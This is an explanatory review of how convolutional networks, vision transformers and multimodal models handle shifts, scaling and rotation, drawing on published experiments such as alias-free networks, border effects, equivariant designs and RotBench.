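Adaptive sampling does not guarantee invariance to a shift by half a pixel, because interpolation produces values that were on none of the four grids. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends the guarantee to such shifts by filtering out high frequencies before sampling and replacing the ReLU with polynomial activations.

Raising a signal to a whole-number power adds only a limited number of new waves, so a sufficiently fine grid can still represent the result. After an ideal blur, the sum of the squared samples does not depend on the grid, but the sum of the cubes can, although Chaman and Dokmanić state that the sum is independent of the grid for any whole-number power. For example, a wave that repeats every three samples can have the values 1, −0.5, −0.5, and half a step later the samples are 0.5, −1, 0.5. The squares add up to 1.5 both times,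 but the cubes add up to 0.75 and then −0.75. Alias-free networks therefore interpolate the responses onto a finer grid before the activation and return to the coarser grid afterwards.

Vision transformers have further obstacles to translation invariance. Cutting an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, and absolute position encodings make each patch's features depend on its location. Standard attention also applies a softmax to the similarity scores between patches, and this operation is not equivariant to shifts by a fraction of a patch.

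*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) modifies XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of patches. It compares two channels by multiplying them position by position and summing the products. The sum stays the same when both channels shift together, so the attention weights are invariant and the output moves with the picture. XCiT also forms its patches gradually, through several convolutions with small strides instead of one with a large stride. Michaeli and Soudry removed the positional encodings and filtered out high frequencies at the strides and activations. They compared the result with the original XCiT and with a version that uses adaptive sampling, again with circular shifts.

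| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version falls slightly short of 100% because it keeps GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Polynomial activations would have brought it to 100% but reduced accuracy too much. The difference from the original is larger when an adversary can choose the worst of 169 shifts of up to six pixels, in which case the original labels 70.9% of the photographs correctly and the alias-free version 81.3%. The alias-free version takes seven times as long to train, mainly because of the repeated changes of grid.

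### Borders and absolute position

Even a network with perfect sampling can detect where an object is if the picture has borders. In the earlier example of a bright bar in a row of eight pixels, a filter responded to the bar's rising edge. When the bar was at the left border, the response disappeared and the maximum fell from 1 to 0. At the right border the rising edge is still inside the picture, so the maximum would stay at 1. The pooled result therefore depends on position, even though the filter has the same weights everywhere.

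Most networks surround each layer's input with zeros so that the output has the same size. The centre of the filter is applied to every pixel, but its outer weights are never applied to some of the pixels near the border. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5 by 5 filter and global max-pooling to classify whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right. An invariant network would do no better than chance, but this one classified every patch correctly.

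The effect reaches far into the image because each additional layer spreads it further inward. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the task with photographs surrounded by black borders of increasing width. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations when they were 128 pixels from the edge, which is farther than any pixel in a 224-pixel-wide image is from its nearest edge. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, failed when the locations were far from the edge.

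Networks also use this information when the task does not require it. In another experiment, the classes were "red block left of green" and "green block left of red". During training, the first class always appeared near the top of the picture and the second near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other swapped it.

| Border handling | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, swapped |
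|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, output same size as input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider band of zeros | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The first two networks had mostly learned the height of the blocks instead of their order. With the wider band, every weight of the filter is applied to every pixel, so height doesn't help. Wrap-around has the same effect, but it joins opposite sides of the image, which can put green to the left of red when it is actually to the right.

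On a subset of ImageNet, the wider band raised ResNet-18's consistency under diagonal shifts from 86.4% to 88.4%. Zhang's blur raised it to 88.3%, and both together raised it to 90.0%, so borders and aliasing seem to reduce consistency by similar amounts there. With only 50 training photographs per class, the band also raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. Kayhan and van Gemert add that position can be useful evidence, since photographs usually have the sky at the top.

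### Shifts from a moving camera

When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. This changes the information in the picture, so the guarantees for circular shifts do not apply. Chaman and Dokmanić tested adaptive sampling with ordinary zero padding and randomly shifted crops of CIFAR-10 pictures. It raised ResNet-18's consistency from 90.8% to 95.1%, no more than a strong blur did. Combining the two raised consistency to 96.3%.

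In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel. They checked both the label and the features. To check the features, they found which of 1,300 other photographs of the same class had the most similar features.

| Network | Same label, random shift | Same nearest photograph, random shift | Same nearest photograph, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
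| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 99.1% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

For DINOv2, at least one one-pixel shift changes the nearest photograph in 38% of cases. This test is strict because the two best matches among 1,300 candidates from one class may be almost equally close, so a tiny change in the features can swap them. The 38% figure is compatible with *What DINO saw*, in which shifting the picture hardly changed the average quality of DINOv2's segmentation.

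Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method scores every crop of the picture with a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the original and the shifted picture have the same highest-scoring crop, the network receives identical pixels. The rule does not have to find the object, and even a random filter works. With such a filter, the share of photographs for which DINOv2's nearest match stayed the same under every one-pixel shift rose from 62.4% to 94.7%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The method fails when the shift moves that crop out of the picture or brings in a higher-scoring one.

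### Maps of sensitivity over all shifts

*Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) introduced the translation-sensitivity map to show what happens when an object moves across the frame, which one-pixel tests do not show. The map has one cell for each shift of up to ten pixels horizontally and vertically, 441 in all. Each cell gives the distance between the network's outputs for the original and shifted pictures, divided by the typical distance between outputs for different classes. A value of 1 means that the shift changes the output as much as switching to a picture of a different class typically does. Zeiler and Fergus's plots lacked this control.

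Kauderer-Abrams trained small networks on handwritten digits, using either 50,000 centred digits or 12,500 digits in four random positions each. All networks trained on shifted digits were much less sensitive to shifts than any trained on centred ones. Even a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive to shifts than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. More layers and larger filters also helped, but much less. Kauderer-Abrams concludes that augmenting the training data is the most important factor in translation invariance.

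In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) made similar maps with cosine similarity and compared the last convolutional layer with the final output. The output was much less sensitive to translation, and they conclude that the fully connected layers provide most of the invariance. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Cosine similarity counts a response as changed if it has moved along the grid, even though convolution should move it when the image moves. Cosine similarity also tends to be lower for longer lists of numbers, as they note, and in the digit networks the convolutional layer has 750 numbers and the output has 10.

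They also varied the size of the last grid. On digits, sensitivity dropped clearly when the grid shrank to a single position, where a response cannot change position. On CIFAR-10, grid size made little difference, but the smallest grid tested was 2 by 2, so the experiment did not show the effect of a single-position grid.

The most detailed maps come from *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* by Lee, Yang and Wang (2020). They cut 200 objects out of photographs, placed each on a white background at every possible position and computed features for the resulting 6.5 million pictures. The maps for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 all show a regular grid pattern where similarity rises and falls as the object moves by a few pixels. Zhang's blur removed or weakened the pattern, as one would expect if aliasing caused it.

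Over longer distances the blur made little difference. For small objects, the average similarity between ResNet-50's features for an object in the top left corner and elsewhere was 0.921 without the blur and 0.909 with it. A linear classifier could also tell from the features whether a large object was in the left or right half of the picture, with 99.2% accuracy for the original ResNet-50 and 99.0% for the blurred one. ResNet-50 averages each channel over all positions before its last layer, so information about position can remain only because of sampling errors or borders. The blur barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, so borders are the more likely source.

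Features also stayed more similar under horizontal shifts than under vertical ones, which fits the smaller axis for horizontal shifts in Zeiler's thesis. Lee and colleagues suspected that the left-right flips used in training caused this, but an AlexNet trained briefly without flips showed the same bias.

### Architecture or training data?

Kauderer-Abrams's finding that data matters more than architecture applies to the designs tested in that study. All of them ended in fully connected layers, and a few 2-by-2 pooling windows cannot compensate for a shift of ten pixels. None used global pooling or blurred sampling, the two design changes that matter most for translation invariance.

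Zhang compared blurring and augmentation directly, using a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with circular shifts. The table gives the consistency.

| | Trained without shifts | Trained with shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Strongest blur | 98.1% | 98.8% |

Here the blur helped more than augmentation, and adding augmentation to it helped little. When Zhang let the network adjust the blur during training, accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for a filter five positions wide. Networks are trained to produce correct labels, which they can do without treating every shift alike.

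Much larger training sets narrow the gap but do not close it. DINOv2 was trained on far more images than the alias-free convolutional network and is more accurate on ImageNet (84.1% against 74.9%). In Shifman and Weiss's test, however, its label stayed the same under every one-pixel camera shift for only 93.5% of the photographs, compared with 97.3% for the alias-free network.

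## Why do networks tolerate scaling better than rotation?

Networks most likely tolerate scaling better because their training photographs show objects at many sizes but mostly upright. Training on these photographs makes a network's features less invariant to rotation than they were with random starting weights, while their invariance to scaling stays about the same on average. Geometry probably contributes too, because enlarging a picture doesn't change the direction of its edges. But part of the reported gap comes from tests that compare large rotations with modest changes in size.

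### Rotations and enlargements of equal size

In a 224-pixel image, a 10% enlargement moves the midpoint of an edge, 112 pixels from the centre, by 11 pixels. A 10° rotation moves the same point by 19.5 pixels. The two match at a rotation of about 5.7°. Larger rotations need much larger enlargements to match them:

| Rotation | Enlargement that moves every pixel as far |
|---|---|
| 5.7° | 1.1 times |
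| 29° | 1.5 times |
| 60° | 2 times |
| 90° | 2.4 times |
| 180° | 3 times |

Shrinking a picture moves each pixel towards the centre, so no pixel can move farther than its original distance from the centre. Rotating the picture about its centre by more than 60° moves each pixel farther than that. A test that draws its angles from the whole circle therefore includes rotations that displace pixels more than any reduction in size could.

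Few published comparisons account for how far each transformation moves the pixels. In Lenc and Vedaldi's test of AlexNet, the quarter turn moved each pixel 4.8 times as far as the resizing did. A rotation of 17° would move the pixels about as far as the resizing, and AlexNet may well handle it better. For tiny transformations, Gruver and colleagues found little difference between rotation and scaling in how a ResNet-50's layers contributed to the error, so the gap may be mainly due to large rotations.

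Distance is only one way to compare the size of a rotation with that of a scaling. Another is how much of the picture stays in the frame. Turning a photograph upside down keeps all of it, whereas enlarging it threefold pushes eight ninths of it out. By that measure the half turn is the milder change, so a network's failure on it is harder to attribute to lost content.

### A stability bound that treats both alike

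A general theory of convolutional networks might predict the gap between scaling and rotation. The best-known result of this kind is for scattering networks, which *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) introduced. A scattering network has the layered structure of a convolutional network, but its filters are fixed wavelets (short, localized waves) instead of learned ones. Each wavelet comes in several sizes and orientations. Each layer filters its input and takes absolute values, and a final step averages the responses over a window of width 2^J.

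Mallat describes a deformation by its displacement τ(x), so that the deformed image L_τ f has the value f(x − τ(x)) at the point x. If S_J f stands for the scattering features of f, the bound is

‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≤ C ‖U f‖₁ K(τ), with

K(τ) = 2^(−J) ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞ max( log(‖Δτ‖∞ / ‖∇τ‖∞), 1 ) + ‖Hτ‖∞.

Here ‖τ‖∞ is the largest displacement, and ‖Δτ‖∞ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. The gradient norm ‖∇τ‖∞ measures how fast the displacement changes from point to point, and ‖Hτ‖∞ measures how fast that rate changes. The term ‖U f‖₁ adds up the strength of the responses in each layer before the final averaging, and must be finite. The constant C is the same for all images and all smooth deformations with ‖∇τ‖∞ of at most 1/2.

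The first term is the cost of moving things, and it halves whenever the averaging window doubles. For images of limited extent and a large enough window, Mallat simplifies the bound to

‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≤ C ‖U f‖₁ ( ‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞ ),

with a constant that depends on the extent of the images.

Scaling has the displacement τ(x) = sx, so its gradient norm is |s|. A rotation by θ has the displacement x − Rx, where R is the rotation matrix, and its gradient norm works out as 2 sin(θ/2). Both displacements are linear in x, so ‖Hτ‖∞ is zero for both. The bound is therefore C‖U f‖₁ |s| for scaling and C‖U f‖₁ · 2 sin(θ/2) for rotation. Whenever |s| equals 2 sin(θ/2), the two bounds are identical. (Mallat measures the displacement at the point where a pixel arrives, so a 10% enlargement has an s of 0.091 and matches 5.2° instead of 5.7°.)

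The condition on the gradient norm allows enlargements up to a factor of two, but only rotations up to 29°. With a larger constant, Mallat extends the bound to gradient norms below 1, which covers every enlargement but only rotations below 60°.

An upper bound doesn't show whether the features actually change that much. For enlargement, Mallat also proves a lower bound of s‖f‖/2. The enlarged picture has a larger norm, and the scattering transform preserves norms, so the features must change. Rotation doesn't change the norm, so this argument doesn't apply to it. If anything, the theory allows more stability under rotation than under scaling.

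A scattering network has a wavelet for each of its built-in orientations, while a trained network has only the filters it has learned. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the main reason why scattering theory does not carry over to ordinary networks, and also lists differences in connections, pooling and nonlinearities. General stability to small deformations therefore doesn't explain why networks tolerate scaling better than rotation, and any explanation must treat angle and size differently.

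### Pooling and smooth filters

Trained networks do not depend on pooling for stability, although pooling is the textbook explanation. Ruderman and colleagues warped ImageNet photographs by moving each point of a 5 by 5 grid up to 10 pixels in each direction and bending the picture smoothly between the points. For every layer, they divided the resulting change in the features by the typical distance between the features of two different photographs.

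With random starting weights, networks with max-pooling were more stable than networks with strided convolutions. After training, both were nearly equally stable in every layer. Pooling had made the untrained networks more stable than the task required, and training made them more sensitive. On CIFAR-10, Ruderman and colleagues found that networks using five different downsampling methods also became similarly stable after training.

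They attribute the final stability largely to smooth filters. They measure a filter's roughness as the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights, divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. A row of weights (1, 1, −1, −1) has one jump of 2, so its roughness is 2/4 = 0.5, while (1, −1, 1, −1) has three such jumps, so its roughness is 6/4 = 1.5. Each filter gives a response of 4 to a pattern identical to its own weights. If the pattern moves one place to the right and a zero enters on the left, the smooth filter's response drops to 1 and the rough filter's drops to −3, which a ReLU sets to zero.

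Random networks with smoother filters were more stable. In artificial tasks where each class consisted of warped copies of one digit, stronger warping led the networks to learn smoother filters. These results support smoothness as a cause of stability in general, but a smooth filter tolerates any small displacement, whether it comes from a shift, an enlargement or a rotation. Ruderman and colleagues didn't test scaling and rotation separately, and neither pooling nor smoothness obviously explains why networks would tolerate scaling better than rotation.

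### Shared filters and straight edges

A convolutional network applies each filter at every position but in only one orientation, which is a good reason to expect it to tolerate shifts better than rotations. This doesn't explain why it tolerates scaling better than rotation, because the network also applies each filter in only one size.

Scaling an image preserves the orientation of its straight edges, but rotation changes it. Suppose the left half of a picture is black and the right half white. Enlarging the picture about any point leaves the edge vertical. The edge may move sideways, but convolution already handles shifts. Rotating the picture by 30° tilts the edge, so a different filter has to respond. A corner between two straight lines also looks the same at any magnification but changes orientation when rotated.

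This fits the first layer of AlexNet, where 99% of the channels were invariant to resizing and only 44% to a quarter turn. Mallat's bound doesn't reflect this difference because it has to hold for every image, including images made entirely of fine stripes, which do change when enlarged because the spacing between the stripes grows.

The argument from edge geometry is weaker for whole objects. Enlarging a picture of a dog moves the eyes and nose farther apart, and a unit that responds to a dog's face must still respond when those distances change. Something other than edge geometry must explain this tolerance.

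### Objects of many sizes, mostly upright

People photograph dogs from near and far, but seldom upside down. A network trained on such pictures gains from recognizing a small dog as well as a large one, and gains almost nothing from recognizing an inverted one. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tested this idea on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Their invariance score is

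(b − d) / b,

where d is the cosine distance between the features of a picture and its transformed copy, and b is the distance between two randomly chosen pictures. If a transformation changes the features by 0.1 and random pictures are 0.5 apart, the score is 0.8.

In a comparison of trained and untrained networks, training raised invariance to shifts and lowered invariance to rotation. It left average invariance to enlargement unchanged, though the scores varied less from picture to picture. The rotations were the same before and after training, so differences in the size of the transformations tested can't explain the drop in rotation invariance. The drop is therefore better evidence than any direct comparison of rotation scores with scaling scores.

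On average, the networks were no more invariant to enlargement after training than before it. This does not fit well with the simplest explanation, that varied object sizes teach a network to ignore size. Training did make the networks lose rotation invariance. One plausible reason is that an untrained network's final features mostly reflect overall colour and texture, which rotation preserves, while training replaces them with detectors for upright objects and their parts.

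Bouchacourt and colleagues also looked for the transformations that account for differences between photographs of the same class. They took two pictures of one class, transformed one and checked whether its features moved closer to those of the other. No single transformation made the features more similar on average across all classes. The best transformation for each class raised the similarity by 3.4%, and 78% of these best transformations changed colour or brightness instead of geometry.

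Rotation ranked first for fabric-like classes such as velvet and wool. Fabric has no right way up, so this is to be expected if the search picks up real variation in the photographs. Transformations were also more likely to be among a class's five best if training had increased invariance to them, though this is only a correlation. The search can't find a transformation that the network used for it already ignores completely, because applying that transformation changes no similarity.

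### Random crops

Standard training crops may also explain the difference, since they change an object's size and position but not its angle. The usual method cuts out between 8% and 100% of a photograph's area and resizes the piece to a fixed size, so an object can appear up to 3.5 times as tall as in the full picture.

Bouchacourt and colleagues separated the two effects by training a ResNet-18 with different crops.

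| Training crops | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Fixed size, always central | 63.5% |
| Random size, always central | 67.8% |
| Fixed size, random position | 67.9% |
| Fixed size, picture shifted by up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Random size and position (the usual recipe) | 70.1% |

Shifts alone recovered 86% of the improvement. The crops also barely raised the network's invariance to enlargement, even though they often enlarge objects. They are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between scaling and rotation. Lin and colleagues found higher scores after augmentation, but their test combined all three transformations, so it doesn't show whether crops are the main cause.

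### When the angle carries the label

A network may also keep track of orientation because it needs it to tell some images apart, such as a 6 from a 9. If this were the main reason networks tolerate scaling better than rotation, forcing a network to ignore rotation should make it noticeably worse at recognizing upright pictures.

*Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) reports how invariance to quarter turns affects accuracy. On upright digits, a network whose output cannot change under quarter turns classified 97.7% correctly, against 98.5% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, an exactly invariant network scored 1.4 points lower than a nearly identical one that was not held to exact invariance. On ImageNet the two scored 72.6% and 72.5%, so invariance to quarter turns did not lower accuracy there.

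ImageNet labels apparently don't depend much on which way up the picture is. Labels for photographs of scenes depend on it more, as Hölzl and colleagues' results on SUN397 showed, so the angle matters for some tasks. But ImageNet networks seem to be sensitive to rotation mainly because nothing in their training penalizes that sensitivity.

### Training on rotated pictures

If upright photographs cause the problem, adding rotated ones to the training data should reduce it. Schlesinger and colleagues trained ordinary networks with and without random rotations on six kinds of task, including recognizing images, colorizing grey pictures and predicting the flow of a fluid. For pictures, they used four network designs, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and they repeated each training run ten times. They compared the similarities between images in the final layer before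 and after rotating the images a quarter turn.

Training with rotations made the final layer more consistent on most tasks, but not on colorization. Schlesinger and colleagues think this is because colorization relies more on texture than on position. Grass has much the same texture in any orientation, so a network that colours it green may gain little from training on rotated copies.

A network that is more consistent on average can still fail at some angles. In 2019 Engstrom and colleagues tested classifiers on the worst combination of rotation and shift for each picture, which is much stricter than taking an average. For example, if a network fails on 5% of pictures at each of ten angles, and the failures are independent, it will fail on about 40% of pictures at one or more of those angles. Bouchacourt and colleagues report that Engstrom's team found that networks trained on rotated and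 shifted copies still failed on pictures transformed in the same ways.

Augmentation with rotated images also takes up more of a fixed-size network's capacity, because the network has to learn separate filters for many orientations. In the digit experiments by Edixhoven and colleagues, a small ordinary network scored 98.5% on upright digits and 91.6% on digits at all angles. Networks with built-in quarter turns scored about 96.9% on the rotated digits. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because rotated digits are harder to tell apart.

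Rotation isn't always harder to learn than shifts or scaling. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied transformers on three-dimensional point clouds. They found that rotation needed more augmented copies than shifts or scaling within the trained range, but that shifts were the hardest to extend beyond it.

### Networks with built-in rotation

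A group-equivariant network applies each filter in several orientations and stores the responses in separate channels. With quarter turns, each filter produces four channels. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates the grid of responses in each channel and reorders the four channels in a fixed way. Filters in later layers cover all four channels and are rotated in the same way, so this relationship holds throughout the network. At the end, averaging over positions and then taking the maximum over the four orientations gives an output that stays the same under quarter turns.

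An exactly equivariant network can recognise turned pictures without training on them. Edixhoven and colleagues trained networks on upright pictures and tested them on pictures in all four quarter-turn orientations. The ordinary ResNet-18 labelled 70.0% of upright ImageNet photographs correctly but averaged 48.1% over the four orientations, so it labelled only about 41% of the turned photographs correctly. The exactly equivariant version scored 72.6% both on upright photographs and over all four orientations.

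Equivariant networks need more computation than ordinary networks with the same number of weights. To keep the number of weights the same, Edixhoven and colleagues used half as many filters. Suppose an ordinary layer turns 100 channels into 100 new ones, which takes 100 × 100 filterings. The equivariant layer has 50 filters in four orientations each, so it turns 200 channels into 200 new ones, which takes 200 × 200 filterings, or four times as many. Edixhoven and colleagues suggest that the extra computation, rather than the symmetry, may explain why equivariant networks were also more accurate on upright photographs.

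Quarter turns cover only four angles. Steerable networks handle finer rotations with filters whose responses at one angle can be calculated from their responses at others. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated pictures in half-degree steps and measured how far the similarities between images departed from perfect agreement. The departure peaked at 0.51 in a network with no built-in rotation and at 0.04 in one with 16 built-in orientations. By this measure, 16 orientations keep errors small at the angles in between, although the measure is not very sensitive to aliasing.

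Some fields have nevertheless moved away from built-in symmetry. Schlesinger and colleagues cite protein-structure models such as AlphaFold 3, which learn from rotated examples instead, and findings that ordinary networks can perform better with the same amount of computation.

### How subsampling breaks the symmetry

A group-equivariant network can lose its guarantee of equivariance because of the image's width. For example, a max-pooling layer with windows of two and a stride of two reduces the row of responses (1, 0, 0, 0, 9) to (1, 0), because its windows cover the first four places and leave out the fifth. If the row is reversed to (9, 0, 0, 0, 1), the layer gives (9, 0), whereas an equivariant layer would give (0, 1), the reverse of the first result. The windows always start at the left border, so reversing the row changes which response they leave out.

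Edixhoven and colleagues prove that a layer is exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if

(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the input, k the width of the filter or pooling window, and s the stride. The windows then reach exactly from one border to the other. In the example, (5 − 2) mod 2 is 1, so the condition fails, and with a row of six it would hold.

They checked the condition by training a tiny equivariant network to distinguish a picture from the same picture rotated by a quarter turn, which an invariant network can't do. With a filter width of three and a stride of two, the network told the two apart perfectly for a 32-pixel picture and failed for a 33-pixel one.

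Networks use this loophole even when the task doesn't require it. During training on ImageNet at the usual 224 pixels, the equivariance error in the last stage of a ResNet-18 rose above its value at random initialization. The error in the last stage also rose on the tissue slides of PatchCamelyon (PCam), which have no right way up. The table compares the accuracy of networks with and without the loophole, each trained on its dataset's ordinary pictures.

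| Dataset and test | Ordinary | Equivariant, condition broken | Equivariant, condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, upright | 70.0% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, four orientations | 48.1% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, upright | 93.2% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, four orientations | 52.7% | 79.2% | 93.4% |
| PatchCamelyon, as supplied | 85.4% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| PatchCamelyon, four orientations | 82.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

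Breaking the condition lowered performance on ImageNet by 12.5 points across the four orientations and did not improve it on upright photographs. On CIFAR-10, it raised performance by 1.4 points on upright pictures but lowered it by 14 points across all four orientations. These losses support the view that networks tolerate scaling better than rotation because their training pictures are upright. A network trained on upright pictures learns to tell orientations apart if it has even a small chance to do so.

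### Rotated photos in current vision models

Large recent models still differ widely in how well they handle rotation. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, tested five models that estimate camera positions from a set of photographs of a scene. Phones often store an upright portrait shot sideways, with a tag recording the rotation needed to display it correctly, and the official loaders for four of the five models ignore this tag.

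Shi and Gong used sets of twelve photographs and rotated three in each set sideways. They placed every photograph whole on a white square, so a rotated photograph showed the same content as the upright one. Rotating a photograph should also rotate the predicted camera, so they rotated that camera back before scoring it from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score, all upright | Loss with three photos sideways |
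|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

All five models lost accuracy, but the largest loss was twelve times the smallest, so quarter turns no longer inevitably cause severe losses. The models' outputs gave little indication of these errors. Depth Anything 3 assigned lower confidence to a rotated photo than to an upright one from the same set in only 70% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

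One remedy is to turn the photos upright first. Two small classifiers trained for this purpose corrected 95% to 100% of the rotated photos, but they also turned 3% to 5% of the upright ones. Shi and Gong found that these mistakes lowered every model's score by 0.03 to 0.06 on sets with no rotated photos.

### Recognizing an object and naming its angle

One can ask a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, what a rotated picture shows or how far it has been turned. Features that were completely invariant to rotation would be ideal for recognition, but they would contain no information about the angle. A model that scores poorly at naming angles may therefore still recognize rotated objects.

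Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked models to name the angle. They rotated photographs counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and offered the four angles as possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the results on a set of 50 photographs, without any special prompting:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
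| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

GPT-5 is right on 41% of photographs rotated by 90° and 59% of those rotated by 270°. A model that always noticed a photograph was sideways but couldn't tell which way would get the same scores if it answered 90° in 41% of such cases and 270° in the rest. Whenever the two scores add up to about 100%, the model has done no better than chance at telling the two rotations apart. The sums for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 93% and 90%.

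The human scores are slightly inflated because Niu and colleagues discarded photographs that at least two of their three human judges got wrong. With 50 photographs, differences of a few points between models mean little. The models date from 2025, so the scores don't show what the newest models can do.

Extra images and further training each removed some of the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 71% at 90° and 74% at 270° when it also received three more rotated copies of the photograph and instructions for comparing them. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs raised its score at 180° to about 80%, but gains at 90° kept coming with losses at 270°, and vice versa.

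A model's image features may contain the rotation angle even when its answers are wrong. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) fitted linear formulas that predict the angle from the image features of four open models. The average error was below 3°, although the models themselves couldn't name the angle.

This shows that the features change with rotation in an orderly way, but it does not provide a general angle detector. Each formula worked on rotated copies of a single scene, and copies only a degree apart were split at random between fitting and testing. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gopinath and colleagues used 180 copies of each scene in steps of one degree. These cover half the circle, so the test never required distinguishing 90° from 270°, which the model fails to do in RotBench.

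Predicting the result of a rotation is harder still. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested nine open models on short strings of characters that remain readable upside down, such as 6, which becomes 9. Qwen3.5-VL-9B read 96% of the strings correctly both before and after a half turn. When it saw only the original and had to predict the result of the half turn, it was right 2% of the time. The best model was right 6% of the time.

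A rotated string of this kind is itself an ordinary upright string, so the high reading scores aren't evidence of rotation tolerance. Wang and colleagues repeated the task with typed text instead of pictures, and prediction remained much harder than reading, so the low prediction scores aren't mainly a problem of vision.

Newer commercial models are also better at detecting that an object has turned in depth than at judging how far. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether an object had turned about its vertical axis between two pictures in 97.9% of cases, but it scored only between 34.6% and 53.1% on four kinds of question about how far the object had turned. In a small test with 15° turns in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave the correct direction and angle only for a turn to the right, and it described a turn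 to the left as one to the right.

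## What do visualizations of features show about invariance?

Visualizations show which patterns excite a feature, and when those patterns vary, they show that the feature tolerates some differences between pictures. They suggest that features in later layers tolerate larger changes in position, size and pose. But a set of pictures that strongly excite a feature does not show how its response changes as one picture turns or grows, and how a visualization looks depends partly on the method used. Researchers can use visualizations to find possible invariances, but confirming an invariance requires transforming the input and measuring the response.

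### How a deconvnet works

Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet to find the pattern in a photograph that caused one strong response. It runs the operations of a trained network in reverse and learns nothing itself. The steps are:

1. Run the network on a photograph and record which position held the maximum in each pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Keep one response in one channel and set all others in that layer to zero.
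3. Unpool, which means putting each value back at the position its switch recorded and filling the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify, using a ReLU as in the network itself.
5. Apply the transposed filters. Each value spreads back over the places the filter read from, in proportion to the filter's weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out step 3 where there is no pooling, until the result is a picture made of pixels.

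In the example of the bright bar from the first section, the filter subtracts each pixel from its right neighbour. Max-pooling then keeps the larger response in each pair, leaving out the last response.

| | Bar at pixels 4 to 6 | Bar at pixels 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| After the filter and ReLU | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| After pooling | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
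| Switch of the middle pair | first place | second place |
| After unpooling | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Projection to pixels | 0 0 −1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 −1 1 0 0 0 |

Both projections show a dark pixel followed by a bright one, which is the bar's rising edge. The rest of the bar is missing because it did not cause the response. The pooled responses are the same for both bars, so the edge's position in the projection comes entirely from the switch.

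### The nine strongest images

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected channels in layers 2 to 5 and found each channel's nine strongest responses among ImageNet's validation photographs. They projected each response to pixels separately and showed the nine projections in a grid beside the matching photograph patches. If nine different patterns all excite one channel strongly, the channel must tolerate the differences between them.

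| Layer | What the projections show |
|---|---|
| 2 | corners and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | textures such as meshes, and printed text |
| 4 | parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

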